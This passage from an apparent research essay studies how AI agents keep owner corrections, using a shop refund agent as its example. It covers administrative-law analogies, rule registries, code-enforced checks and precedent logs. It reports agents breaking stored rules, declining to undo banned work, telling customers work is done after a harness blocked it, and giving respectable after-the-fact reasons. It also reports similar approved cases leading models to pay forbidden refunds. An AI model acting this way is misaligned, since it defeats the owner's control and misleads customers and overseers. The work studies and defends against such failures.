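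An agency both makes and applies its rules, whereas in the shop the owner makes the rules and the agent applies them. The owner can change a rule whenever she likes and doesn't owe the agent a reason. An agency has to explain itself because Congress delegated power to it and a court must be able to check how it used that power. The owner's authority over her shop doesn't come from the agent or from anyone the agent represents. Consumer law may separately limit what she can do to customers.

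The agent resembles a junior official, such as one of the Labor Board's judges. It finds the facts, decides whether a case falls under a rule, and applies the rule. Abandoning the rule, one of the three options Marshall listed in *Atchison*, is not open to the agent. It can read an ambiguous word narrowly in a particular case, but it should report the reading so that the owner can accept or reject it. It can make an exception only if the owner has authorised that kind of exception.

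| | Owner | Agent | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make, change or repeal a rule | Yes, without giving reasons | No, but it may propose a change | No |
| Decide whether a case falls under a rule | Yes | Yes, with a recorded reason | No, but can supply facts |
| Make an exception | Yes | Only within authority the owner has given; otherwise it asks | No, but can request one |

The agent must therefore explain its own departures from policy, but the owner need not explain her corrections. An agent that asked her to justify every new instruction would be applying *FCC v. Fox* to the wrong party. It may still point out a consequence she has overlooked. Suppose she shortens the return period from fourteen days to seven. Some customers will have bought games relying on fourteen, and the agent should ask which period applies to them. If she says seven, it should comply, unless that would break the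 law.

*Accardi* fits this arrangement least well, because the Attorney General could not dictate a decision while his regulation stood, whereas the owner can tell the agent to refund one regular customer and leave the rule in force. The case becomes more relevant when the principal is an organisation. If company policy reserves refunds above £500 for the finance director, a shift manager cannot approve one through the chat, even though he normally gives the agent its instructions. The agent has to check both who is talking to it and whether that person may make an exception.

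### What scholars have drawn from law for AI

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares language models with judges. A judge facing a new case looks for patterns in rules and past decisions and, if several outcomes fit, chooses between them by considering principles such as justice or policy. Caputo argues that a model does something similar with patterns in its training data, and that alignment research tries to supply the principles. The paper uses theories of legal interpretation to examine Constitutional AI, which trains a model with a written set of principles, and case-based reasoning, which guides it with examples.

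This concerns how a model should acquire and apply values in general. A judge is a poor example for an agent that must keep a correction, because judges help make the law they apply. In a common-law system, a judge's decision becomes a precedent, and when existing law doesn't settle a case, the judge fills the gap. An agent that reasoned like this could treat its own mistaken refund as authority for the next one.

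*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, by Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh (2021), is closer to administrative law. Cobbe and colleagues observe that judicial review looks at the whole process behind a decision, and argue that organisations should keep records that allow the same kind of scrutiny of automated decisions. Their framework covers commissioning a system, building its model, using it to make decisions, and investigating afterwards. It therefore supports recording what the refund agent had in its context when it acted. But they are mainly concerned with holding organisations to account for decisions about people, not with whether an agent obeys the organisation that runs it.

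The six tests and the division of authority between owner and agent are extrapolations from the cases and go beyond both works. Their value depends on whether they identify failures that owners care about.

### Objections to the analogy

Administrative law exists to protect people from the power of the state, and a shop owner needs no such protection from her own software. This difference somewhat weakens the case for applying the tests on publication and exceptions, which courts developed largely for the benefit of the people affected. It matters much less for the other tests. Scalia argued in *Allentown Mack* that subordinates cannot apply a rule, and supervisors cannot check its application, if the stated rule differs from the real one. That is true of any organisation that works by written rules. Customers also have an interest in fair treatment, even though they have no authority over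 the agent.

A more serious objection is that an agency obeys these requirements because a court can set its decisions aside. No court reviews the refund agent's log, and the prospect of losing a case doesn't deter a model. The tests can't make an agent comply, so something else has to enforce them. A harness can do this better than a court in one respect, because it can block a refund before the money leaves, whereas a court usually acts months or years later. But a harness can reliably block only what it can recognise, and it can detect a missing reason much more easily than it can judge whether a recorded reason is good.

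Officials can also give reasons other than the ones they acted on. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The Commerce Secretary had said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights law. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early on and that his staff had then looked for another department to request it. The Court could see this because it had internal documents from before the decision as well as the official explanation.

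A language model can do the same without intending to mislead, because it can produce a respectable reason for almost any action. The experiment by Okcu and colleagues showed that reasoning written just before an action can influence it, but not that any particular reason in a log caused the action. The owner should therefore treat a recorded reason as a claim to check. If the agent writes "customer reports scratched disc; owner approved", she can look for the customer's message and her own approval. An entry such as "in the interests of good service" gives her nothing to check, so she should count the departure as unexplained.

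### Does review make officials more consistent?

Even for human officials, it is uncertain how much review improves decisions. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Daniel Ho, Cassandra Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) studies a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from veterans who were denied benefits. For more than a decade, the Board randomly selected a small share of its judges' draft decisions for quality review. Staff lawyers checked these drafts for legal errors and wrote to the judge about any they found, so the judge could correct the decision before the Board issued it.

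Because the selection was random, reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have been alike except for the review. Ho and colleagues compared them using records of nearly 600,000 cases. If review worked, veterans should have appealed reviewed decisions less often, and the higher court should have overturned fewer of them. The researchers found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals.

They attribute this to the programme's two incompatible purposes. It was supposed to correct errors, but the Board also used it to measure and report its own accuracy. Each error the reviewers flagged counted against the Board, so a strict review would have lowered the accuracy figure that the programme existed to produce.

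The study tests consistency only indirectly, because it measured appeals and reversals rather than whether different judges decided similar cases alike. It also can't detect a benefit that reached all cases equally, and judges may have taken more care with every draft because they knew the reviewers might pick any of them. The reviewers could only advise, whereas a harness can refuse to carry out an action.

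The conflict of purposes could easily recur with agents. Suppose the owner has a second model review the refund agent's decisions, and the vendor of both models advertises the share that pass. The vendor then has a reason to prefer a lenient reviewer, and a pass rate of 95% might mean only that the reviewer rarely objects. The owner would do better to check a random sample of refunds herself against the rule, the customer's message and the payment record.

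## Does a rule registry make corrections hold?

A rule registry stores corrections as explicit rules, each with its scope, exceptions, date and author. The harness uses it to decide which rules to show the model and, in some designs, to check the model's work. Agents with a registry repeat corrected behaviour less often than agents with ordinary memory, but in the hardest tests they still broke a rule on 35% to 69% of questions. Breaches came close to zero only where code outside the model blocked the forbidden action, but code can recognise only some breaches.

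### Turning a message into a rule

TellOnce, which Zhou and colleagues built after their diagnostic, shows what a full registry has to do. When the user sends a message, a model first reads the message alone and flags it if it might contain a correction. It then reads the recent conversation to work out what words like "again" refer to, and decides whether the correction should last. "From now on, be more detailed" changes the rule, but "be detailed this time" applies to only one answer. In the shop, "refund this one, he's a regular" should likewise leave the registry unchanged.

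If the correction should last, the model extracts the behaviour, scope, conditions and exceptions, and must quote the user's exact words to support the update. It then compares the result with the existing rules and revises or replaces one, adds a new one, or finds that an existing rule already covers the point. This comparison is meant to prevent the January and April refund rules from both remaining in the registry.

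Zhou and colleagues tested these steps separately. Of 192 test instructions, TellOnce rejected all 48 that applied only to the current task and deferred all 24 that didn't make clear when they applied. It admitted 113 of the 120 that were meant to last, and preserved the full meaning of 105. On 16 real corrections that had to fit into an existing library, it chose the right kind of change for 15, but also picked the right rule to change for only 13. Most of its errors came when several existing rules covered related matters.

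Because TellOnce is cautious, it might well store nothing after "You shouldn't have refunded that", like the constraint extractor in the compaction experiments, and the owner would believe she had corrected the agent. The harness could avoid this by asking her whether she means only that order or every opened game.

### The entry for the refund rule

The owner's correction might produce this entry.

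| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Owner's words | "do not refund opened software; if the customer says it was faulty, ask me" |
| Author and date | The owner, in her own chat with the agent, Monday 12 January 2026 |
| Rule | Do not refund opened software |
| Scope | Games and other software that the customer has opened; sealed software and other goods are outside the rule |
| Exception | If the customer reports a fault, ask the owner and wait for her answer before refunding or refusing |
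| Unsettled | Does a download count as opened once the customer has activated the key? Ask the owner |
| Duration | Until the owner changes or withdraws it |
| Single approvals | Record the order number and leave the rule in force |
| Replaces | Nothing |
| Check before a refund | If the item is opened software, block the refund unless the log contains the owner's approval for this order |
| Check before a refusal | If the customer reported a fault, block the refusal until the owner has answered |

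Without the second check, the agent could still turn away the customer with the scratched disc.

The word "opened" makes the first check hard to apply. The shop's database records that the item is software and whether the owner approved the refund, but not whether the customer broke the seal. In practice, a model will have to infer that from what the customer wrote.

### How TellOnce prepares and runs checks

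TellOnce handles each rule in one of four ways. If code can check whether the agent followed the rule, such as a word limit on replies, TellOnce writes a program to do so. If checking requires interpretation, it writes instructions for a second model to do the check. A clear rule that can't be checked reliably stays in the library as advice to the agent. An ambiguous rule stays inactive, and the agent never sees it.

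Before using a check, TellOnce writes three to nine test cases. For the refund rule, these might include an opened game with no approval (a breach), an opened game with approval (compliance) and opened headphones (not applicable). A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the intended answers. TellOnce activates the check only if those labels match the intended answers and the check gets every case right.

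The check returns satisfied, violated, not applicable or unknown. The software also has an error code for checks that fail to run. Depending on when the check runs, a violation can stop an action before it happens, require the agent to fix a file it has just written, or send a draft reply back for revision. The agent gets at most three revision requests per user message, and it can appeal a judgment once per reply.

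An "unknown" result doesn't count as compliance, but it doesn't block the action either. That is reasonable for a debug file, which someone can delete later, but wrong for refunds, which would be paid even when the checker couldn't determine whether the game had been opened. The owner should have unknown cases sent to her.

Most rules may never get a check. In a test with 31 rules, the system correctly declined to write checks for 19 that nobody could have judged from the evidence available at run time. It wrote checks for 11 of the other 12, and 8 of those checks passed all their test cases.

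### How many breaches remain

Zhou and colleagues tested the whole system on travel-planning tasks from MemoryArena and on ClawArena, where agents answer a series of questions about a changing workspace. Three simulated users, each with their own preferences, corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze each agent's memory and gave it new tasks with no further corrections.

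The table gives the percentage of questions on which the agent broke at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem, which stores what it learns about the user in a graph, was the best of the rival methods. Both "as text" columns use TellOnce's rules without checks.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | PGMem | All rules as text | Selected rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
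| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

TellOnce had the lowest breach rate in every row, and its task scores were within about 1.6 points of the best competing method's. But many breaches remained, especially with Claude Haiku 4.5, which broke a preference on more than two thirds of ClawArena questions.

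These rates include questions to which no preference applied. This hardly affects the ClawArena results, because agents without memory broke a preference on nearly every question, so one must nearly always have applied. It matters more on MemoryArena, where a preference applied to at least 56.5% of the questions. Luna's rate of 13.6% could be as high as 24% if only those questions were counted.

The two text columns help separate the effect of rewriting a correction as a scoped rule from the effect of checking the work, which the earlier diagnostic couldn't do. For the GPT models, most of the improvement here came from the written rules. On ClawArena, Luna's rate fell by 45 points when it received all the rules as text, by another 5 when it received only those selected for the task, and by another 15 with checks. Haiku improved much less from reading the rules (about 13 points), but checks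 helped it as much as they helped the others. On MemoryArena, checks gave less than three points of further improvement for any model.

The benefit of checking is uncertain. The results come from only three simulated users and varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 16 points on Luna's 49.8%. A more serious problem is that GPT-6 Luna both ran the semantic checks during the tasks and scored the results afterwards. The scorer didn't see the checks, but an agent that revises its work until GPT-6 Luna finds no fault has an advantage over agents in the text-only conditions when GPT-6 Luna also does the scoring.

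Some of the remaining breaches must come from preferences that the simulated user never mentioned or that the system failed to store or select, so the breaches do not measure the access–compliance gap alone.

Zoro, a different design described in *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), did far worse in the same comparison. It attaches rules to the steps of a coding agent's plan, and the agent must submit evidence that it followed each rule before it can move on. In Ma and colleagues' own test of 36 coding sessions, this raised rule-following from 51% to 80%. On ClawArena, Luna with Zoro broke a preference on 99.3% of questions, almost the same as with no memory. Perhaps answering a question gave Zoro no plan to attach rules to. Whatever the cause, a registry's results in one kind of work are a poor guide to its results in another.

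### Supplying a rule at the right moment

Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, put more weight on when the agent receives a rule. Their benchmark, DC-Bench, has 71 scenarios in which an agent works as a financial analyst or in customer support. The agent receives corrections while working on one company and has to apply them to another in a later session, so repeating them is not enough. The tools return prearranged results, and GPT-4 scores the output, with additional programmed checks in some scenarios. With no memory, the agent scored 10%. Vahdat and Vaezipoor then tested five versions of their system.

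| What the version added | Score |
|---|---|
| Pieces of old sessions, retrieved by search | 55% |
| Labels on the pieces, including which messages were corrections | 63% |
| Links between decisions, people and evidence, with further searches during the job | 70% |
| Rules that a model derives from the agent's own failed tool calls | 82% |
| Corrections rewritten as rules, with triggers, handling of conflicts, and delivery between tool calls | 95% |

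In the final version, a model identifies the point in the old session where the rule would have prevented the mistake, and links the rule to that point. When a new job reaches a similar point, the harness adds the rule before the next model call. For example, it would add the refund rule just after the agent looks up an order and finds that it was for software. This timing fits the evidence that text just before an action affects it more than text from forty customers earlier. The final version added an average of 159 tokens per query, compared with 1,705 for the first version.

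Each version changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the scores how much the timing contributed. Nearly all of the increase from 70% to 82% came from ten scenarios about patterns in failed tool calls, where the score rose from 0% to 78%. Nobody had corrected these patterns, so the increase had little to do with corrections.

A registry seems to help even when the original conversation is still in the context, but most of the measured gain may come from the same ten failed-tool-call scenarios. In the 54 scenarios where Vahdat and Vaezipoor kept the conversation, the agent scored 69% with the conversation alone and 90% with the registry as well. On the failed-tool-call patterns, it scored 0% with the conversation alone and over 80% with the registry. If all ten of those scenarios were among the 54, they would account for about 15 of the 21 points, leaving a fairly small gain for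 corrections that a user had typed.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor acknowledge that they built the system, the benchmark and the scoring rubrics, and adapted some of the rival methods themselves. But the final version scored between 93% and 97% on five other models, so the result doesn't depend on one model. These scores can't be compared with TellOnce's, because each scenario in their benchmark starts with an empty memory and tests a narrow point, while a ClawArena question counts as a breach if the agent breaks any preference.

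When a person corrects a rule again, the system replaces their earlier correction with the new one. If two people disagree, it applies the rule of whoever is asking. If that doesn't settle the conflict, it applies the rule supported by more corrections, and if that doesn't settle it either, it applies neither. Across nine scenarios about rules that change over time, the final version scored 97%, though plain search had already scored 81%.

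Applying the current user's rule works when two analysts prefer different revenue figures. In the shop, it would put customers' rules above the owner's. A majority vote would not help, because most customers would vote for refunds. A registry with more than one kind of user has to rank rules by the authority of whoever wrote them before it considers who is asking.

### Text or code?

In the simplest registry, the harness shows the model a rule and relies on the model to follow it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measures the benefit of stronger methods. The paper's agent runs a project over 44 messages. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and mentions finished steps again without wanting them redone. A run succeeds only if the agent makes no mistakes.

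On ten-step projects, Qwen3-235B without reasoning succeeded in 38% of runs when it had only the conversation. Adding an accurate checklist to every message raised this to 55%. When the harness instead gave the model specific guidance on each request, such as that a step was already done, it succeeded in 84% of runs. This rose to 98% when the harness also blocked forbidden actions. The checklist was always correct, so most of the failures with it were cases where the model had the right information but didn't follow it (the access–compliance gap).

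With reasoning turned on, the same model scored 80%, 80%, 88% and 95%, so better models need enforcement less. Part of the gap between telling and refusing also depends on a scoring choice. The main score counts an agent as acting if it quotes a step's code while declining to do the step. Under a more lenient score, the difference for this model was no longer statistically significant.

Enforcement matters most for corrections that tell an agent to leave a task unfinished. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) found that coding agents follow rules that add a step to their work but not rules that undo it. In 30 attempts, GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, never withdrew a contribution that the project had banned. The refund rule is one of these corrections because it leaves the customer's request for a refund unfulfilled.

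Code can enforce a rule if the forbidden action passes through the harness and the relevant facts are in the data. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed the written policies of three agents, for airline bookings, in-car assistance and medical records. They found that code could enforce 74% of the 126 requirements, nearly always with a simple check, such as whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it. They also give the example of a rule requiring approval for refunds above $50.

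When Hong and colleagues put those enforceable requirements only in the prompt, agents broke at least one requirement in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and on whether the user was trying to trick the agent. With the checks in place, the rate was zero by construction. The agents completed at least as many tasks as before, perhaps because they learned why an action was refused and tried a permitted one instead.

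The requirements that code couldn't enforce concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense, such as whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. Developers can sometimes rewrite such a rule so that code can enforce it. For example, the shop owner could require her own approval for every software refund, sealed or not. The harness would then never have to check whether a game was opened, but she would have to answer many more approval requests.

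The 74% is probably too high for ordinary corrections, because these were policies for agents with a few well-defined tools, and a model wrote the medical one. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* extracted 14,902 instructions from real projects' files and obtained an accepted automatic check for 4,123 of them, or 28%. The checks could inspect only the finished work, where running a linter (a tool that looks for errors in code) leaves no trace. A harness that has access to every command could check more instructions.

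A gate can block an action but can't make a model take one, so it enforces omission rules more easily than commission rules. The owner's "ask me" rule is an exception because the harness can carry it out. When the agent requests a refund on software, the payment tool can pause and send the owner the order and the customer's message.

Enforcement also gives the agent more chances to get things right, which might explain its success. Sharma (2026) tested this in *ContextCov* by comparing two kinds of feedback over 300 programming tasks, with up to five rounds each. Agents with only a written instruction file finished 67.0% of tasks without a violation. Agents that also received feedback from programmed checks reached 88.3%, while those that received criticism from another model reached 50.3%. So extra rounds don't help by themselves. The comparison favours the programmed checks, though, because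 Sharma used the same checks to count violations.

### When the registry is wrong

A check can block more than the rule's author intended. Sharma's system interprets ambiguous instructions strictly, so "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing software packages) makes it block three rival tools everywhere in the project, even if the developer had only one folder in mind. Human reviewers checked a sample of the violations it had flagged in existing code and found that 83% were real. Sharma argues that a wrongly blocked action at least prompts the developer to write a clearer rule. That is true of a package manager, but a customer wrongly refused a refund on a sealed game may shop elsewhere. For rules that need a model's judgement, Sharma's system only warns, which limits the harm from false alarms.

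The harness can also select the wrong rules. As Zhou and colleagues increased their library from 47 rules to 497, the share of relevant rules that the system selected fell from 93% to 80%, and the share of selected rules that were relevant fell from 85% to 70%. In the earlier test, TellOnce preserved the full meaning of 87.5% of lasting corrections. Multiplying that figure by the share of relevant rules selected gives a rough chance that a correction is both stored properly and selected when needed, about 82% with the small library and 70% with the large one. This estimate doesn't include cases where the agent ignores a selected correction.

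When the harness enforces its own judgement, small errors can have large effects. Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the user's requests, and the harness then matched them to the right step about 97.7% of the time instead of always. With enforcement, the share of successful runs fell from 100% to 78%, because the agent obeyed confident but mistaken orders. They also tested a smaller model on PM-Bench, a benchmark in which the agent has to recognise from ordinary text when to do something. The model scored 63% with just the conversation and 55% when the harness enforced its own judgement. In a typical run, the harness refused about 22 of the model's choices, 17 of which were correct.

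Formatting rules are also easy to miss because many registries search for rules whose text resembles the request. As Vahdat and Vaezipoor point out, a rule to "include USD" next to amounts has nothing in common with a question about a company called Beta. Their final system marks such rules as formatting rules and supplies them at the start of every job. A search could also miss the rule "Ask me if it was faulty" if the customer writes only that the game freezes on level three.

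A rule can also make an agent fail at tasks it already handled correctly. DC-Bench includes a scenario where a learned rule should not carry over to the new case. The agent with no memory got it right every time. With plain search, its score fell to 40%, and with each of the next three versions it was zero. The final version scored 100%, and it also preserved the agent's success in every other scenario the agent could handle without memory. An owner who tests only opened games would miss this failure. She should also run the agent with the registry turned off and look for cases that it gets right only then.

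Finally, a refusal can mislead the customer. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the harness refused 86 actions but didn't notify the agent until the next turn, and in 70 of those cases the agent's reply read as though the work was done. When the harness reported refusals immediately, this happened in none of 89 cases. Without an immediate report, the refund agent could tell a customer that his money is on its way when the payment tool has just blocked the refund.

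### Does the applied rule match the written one?

The first test from administrative law requires the applied rule to match the announced one. A registry that only shows rules to the model often fails this test, as the text columns for TellOnce show. Enforcement by code does much better, but it creates a second version of the rule, because the program that decides refunds follows its own conditions rather than the sentence the owner reads. If the program blocks every software refund, including refunds for sealed games, it is applying a rule the owner never announced, even if it does so consistently. The Labor Board lost *Allentown Mack* over a similar mismatch between its announced and applied rules.

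Such mismatches are common. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* inspected 94 of its accepted checks and found that only 71% faithfully implemented the instruction. The most common fault was treating an example in the instruction as the whole rule. The owner therefore needs to approve the check as well as the sentence. Few shop owners can read code, but she can look through a dozen sample cases with the harness's verdict on each. TellOnce already produces such cases when it validates a check.

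### Can the owner and the agent find the rules?

An owner who can open the registry can see every rule in one place, with her own words and the date beside it, which is much easier than searching old conversations. But somebody still has to maintain the registry. Ma and colleagues interviewed ten programmers who admitted adding to their rule files without revising old entries, and one said that once the file got too bloated, the agent applied rules where it shouldn't.

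Agents rarely look up rules unprompted. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, agents opened the project's policy file in 3.5% of 347 runs where nothing directed them to it, so the harness has to put the applicable rules in the context.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system presents its opening rules as an invented exchange between the user and the agent, placed before the real conversation. This can make the log harder to interpret, because an owner reading it later could mistake the exchange for a correction she had given that day. The harness should label the exchange as generated by the harness.

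Deactivated rules need a label too. If TellOnce finds the refund rule ambiguous about activated downloads, it keeps the whole rule from the agent, including the clear part about opened boxes. The owner could then find her rule in the library and reasonably assume it was in force. The entry should show that the rule is inactive and which question she has to answer to activate it.

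## Does a log of past decisions make an agent more consistent?

Under the owner's rule, it's unclear whether a download counts as opened once the customer has activated the key. She could amend the rule, or she could decide the first such case that reaches her and have the agent use a precedent log to follow her decision in the next one. The log stores the facts, decision and reasons for each past case, and the harness shows the agent the most similar cases when a new request comes in.

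Precedents may help because no rule covers every case. For example, one customer might activate a game key by accident, while another activates hers and finds that the game won't run on her computer. A few decided cases may show what the owner would allow more clearly than a longer rule would. But models also copy the outcomes of earlier cases when they shouldn't. In recent experiments, wrong entries in a log changed models' decisions, and a single correct approval led some models to approve something forbidden.

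### Deciding from earlier cases

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested whether past decisions guide people and language models better than written rules do. In three Reddit communities, the task was to decide whether to keep or remove a comment. For two groups of social media users, it was to rate a post's toxicity on a five-point scale. Some decisions relied on written guidelines and others on 15 past cases.

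In this method, a program first retrieves the past cases whose text is most similar to that of the new case. The person or model then marks each one "Precedent" if its circumstances are close enough to support the same decision, or "Doesn't Apply" if some critical aspect differs. The cases marked "Precedent" automatically determine the final decision.

In four of the five groups, people using precedents matched the group's actual decisions more often than people using guidelines, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. For language models, the gain was 20.8 to 32.9 points. In the fifth group, the AmItheAsshole community, the gains were smaller and could be due to chance. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents help less there because its moderators tolerate ambiguous posts.

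Merely reading similar cases didn't seem to help. After reviewing the 15 cases, participants also gave their own verdict, which didn't have to follow the cases they had marked. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines. Chen and Zhang did not test free verdicts with language models. Each prompt showed the model one past case and asked only whether it applied, so the model never saw several outcomes at once when deciding. A simpler log that puts several cases in the context and lets the model decide lacks that protection.

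The results also depend on the past decisions being right. Chen and Zhang counted a decision as correct if it matched what the group had decided, so every decision in their log was correct by definition. The shop's log would include thirty refunds from before the owner's correction. Precedents also have more to add to community guidelines, which leave a lot unspecified, than to a rule like "do not refund opened software".

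### Changing only the recorded decisions

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the two things an agent can take from a past case, its facts and its outcome. They wrote 310 requests under paraphrases of nine public policies, including Best Buy's on returns and Airbnb's on refunds, and kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some tries and denied on others. For each of these close calls, they wrote six near-copies with a few details changed, three that the policy supported approving and three that it supported denying.

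The model then decided the original request with three near-copies beside it. The near-copies were all marked APPROVE, all marked DENY, or left without a decision. The instructions always told the model to apply the written criteria to the facts of the request.

In one case, a customer asks Steam, an online games shop, to refund a cooperative game because an update has removed the cooperative mode. The customer bought the game nine days earlier and has played it for three hours. The policy guarantees refunds for games bought within the last 14 days and played for under two hours, and leaves other requests to discretion. The three past cases had the same complaint, but one concerned in-game currency, one a player with a cheating ban, and one a game bought 200 days earlier and played for 120 hours. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six tries when these cases were marked DENY, and in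 all six when they were marked APPROVE. In one of the approvals, it cited "similar past cases" in its reason.

Each of those three past cases contained a fact that counted against a refund and was missing from the customer's request, so a careful reader would have ignored all three, whatever their outcomes. The table shows DeepSeek's approval rate over all 65 requests, which was 55.1% without any past cases.

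| Facts of the past cases | Marked APPROVE | No decision shown | Marked DENY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support approval | 44.1% | 33.1% | 5.6% |
| Support denial | 73.6% | 59.2% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by an average of 42 points, and by 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. On a second set of requests under invented policies, the increase was 54 points for DeepSeek and 31 for both Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Letting DeepSeek reason first reduced the increase under the invented policies from 55 to 38 points, though this may be partly because it approved far fewer requests overall when it reasoned.

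The pull was much weaker, at 9 points compared with 43, when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. So a log is probably most dangerous when the search works well. A shop that has just released a faulty game will get dozens of nearly identical requests, and one wrong decision at the top of the search results could affect them all.

### What the facts do

The facts of the past cases pushed decisions the other way. When the past cases were listed without decisions, DeepSeek approved 33% of requests next to cases that deserved approval and 59% next to cases that deserved denial. Luna showed a gap of 21 percentage points in the same direction. One explanation is that the models judge each request by comparison with the past cases. For example, a customer who played for three hours looks worse next to three customers who each played for less than two hours.

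That might be a sensible use of precedent if it moved the model towards the right answer. To check, three people judged 40 of the requests from the written policy alone and agreed on an answer for 39. Cases with approvable facts lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by about 25 points on requests these people would have approved and by about 23 points on requests they would have denied, so the effect isn't only a correction. The comparison is imprecise, though, and the true difference between the two groups could be as large as 25 points in either direction.

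The log is accurate in only two cells of the table. The model approved 44.1% of close calls when the log showed cases that deserved approval marked APPROVE, and 28.7% when it showed cases that deserved denial marked DENY. Without a log, it approved 55.1%, so even an accurate log made the model stricter on these close calls, whichever way the earlier cases had gone.

### Re-deciding the stored cases

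If wrong entries are the problem, the harness could have a model decide each past case again from its facts and show the new decision instead of the stored one. Yao and colleagues tried this on 468 stored cases under the invented policies, after reversing up to half of the recorded decisions.

The check missed the target set in advance, which was to remove at least 70% of the shift that the log caused when a quarter of the decisions were reversed at random. It removed an estimated 31% to 50%, and the true reduction could have been zero. This measure also includes the checking model's own mistakes, which affect decisions even when the log is clean.

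The check looks better in an unplanned analysis of how far decisions moved in the direction of the reversed entries. Without the check, decisions moved by 18 points when the errors were random and by 40 when the errors fell on the cases that search ranked highest. With the check, they moved by less than 10 points either way. Hiding the recorded decisions did about as well against random errors (3 points) but worse against errors in the highly ranked cases (17 points). Most of the stored cases were included because DeepSeek decided them consistently, which gave it an advantage as a checker.

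Re-deciding works for cases that a rule settles. After Monday's correction, for instance, the harness could run the thirty old refunds through the new rule, and most would become refusals. Re-deciding doesn't work for the owner's rulings on open questions, because a model with only the written rule can't reconstruct her decision about activated downloads. Replacing that decision with the model's guess would remove the reason for having a log.

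### When a correct decision leads to a breach

A log without errors can also lead an agent to break a clear rule. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, studied small agents that run on a user's device and decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model. The agents had no log, but each had its earlier decisions in its context, which work much like a log.

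Each agent handled a queue of ten items, such as files to delete or refunds to approve. The seventh item was always restricted. In the refund task, it was a refund above the agent's $200 limit that no manager had approved. The third item was either ordinary or a look-alike. A look-alike had the same kind of restriction, but someone with authority had cleared it. For example, a $2,150 refund with a named manager's approval is a look-alike for a $2,400 refund without one. The agent should release the look-alike, but it commits a breach if it releases the restricted item.

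The precedent effect is the difference that the look-alike makes:

Δ = P(breach | look-alike earlier) − P(breach | ordinary item earlier)

An agent that judged every item on its own facts would have a Δ of zero. All 13 open-weight models tested broke the rule more often after the look-alike than after an ordinary item. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning was the worst affected. Its safe rate (the share of runs without a breach) fell from 94.5% after an ordinary item to 47.1% after the look-alike, a Δ of about 47 points. The safe rate fell from 99.5% to 76.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 100% to 99.7% for Seed-OSS-36B, the least affected model.

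These figures are somewhat unfavourable to the models. Tian and colleagues report each model at the sampling settings where the effect was largest, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The task instructions did not state the restriction, so the agents had to infer it from the item's record. All the models were also small enough to run on one graphics processor. But the effect also appeared in all four models they tested on an existing customer-service benchmark, with reasoning on and an added rule against lifting certain suspensions. Nemotron made the forbidden change in 5% of runs after an ordinary request and in 62% after a permitted look-alike. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate rose only from 0.3% to 2.5%.

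Repeated requests give an agent more chances to make the wrong decision, and customers who are refused a refund can ask again. When Tian and colleagues sent the same restricted request in ten fresh sessions, Nemotron released the item at least once 75% of the time with the look-alike in the queue and 18% of the time without it.

### Following the action instead of the facts

To find out why this happens, Tian and colleagues edited the agents' histories. They took runs in which the agent had released the look-alike, changed only that action, so that the agent had skipped the item or asked the user instead, and had the model decide on the restricted item again. They left the notice that cleared the look-alike in the history. All seven models in the main test were more likely to skip the restricted item if the history showed the agent skipping the look-alike, and more likely to ask if it showed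 the agent asking. Making the same edit to an ordinary item changed the rate of skipping only about a fifth as much. The agents were therefore copying what they had done with a similar item, not just continuing whatever they had been doing.

One similar approved refund was enough to lead models to pay the unapproved $2,400 refund, even when the approved one came eight items earlier. Adding three more had little further effect, but the size of the approved refund mattered a lot. The table shows how often four models paid the unapproved refund, by the size of the approved one.

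| Model | No approved refund | $210 | $800 | $2,150 | $3,000 | $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 14% | 21% | 56% | 55% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1% | 13% | 14% | 29% | 38% | 57% |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 3% | 10% | 17% | 58% | 67% | 40% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 6% | 38% | 6% |

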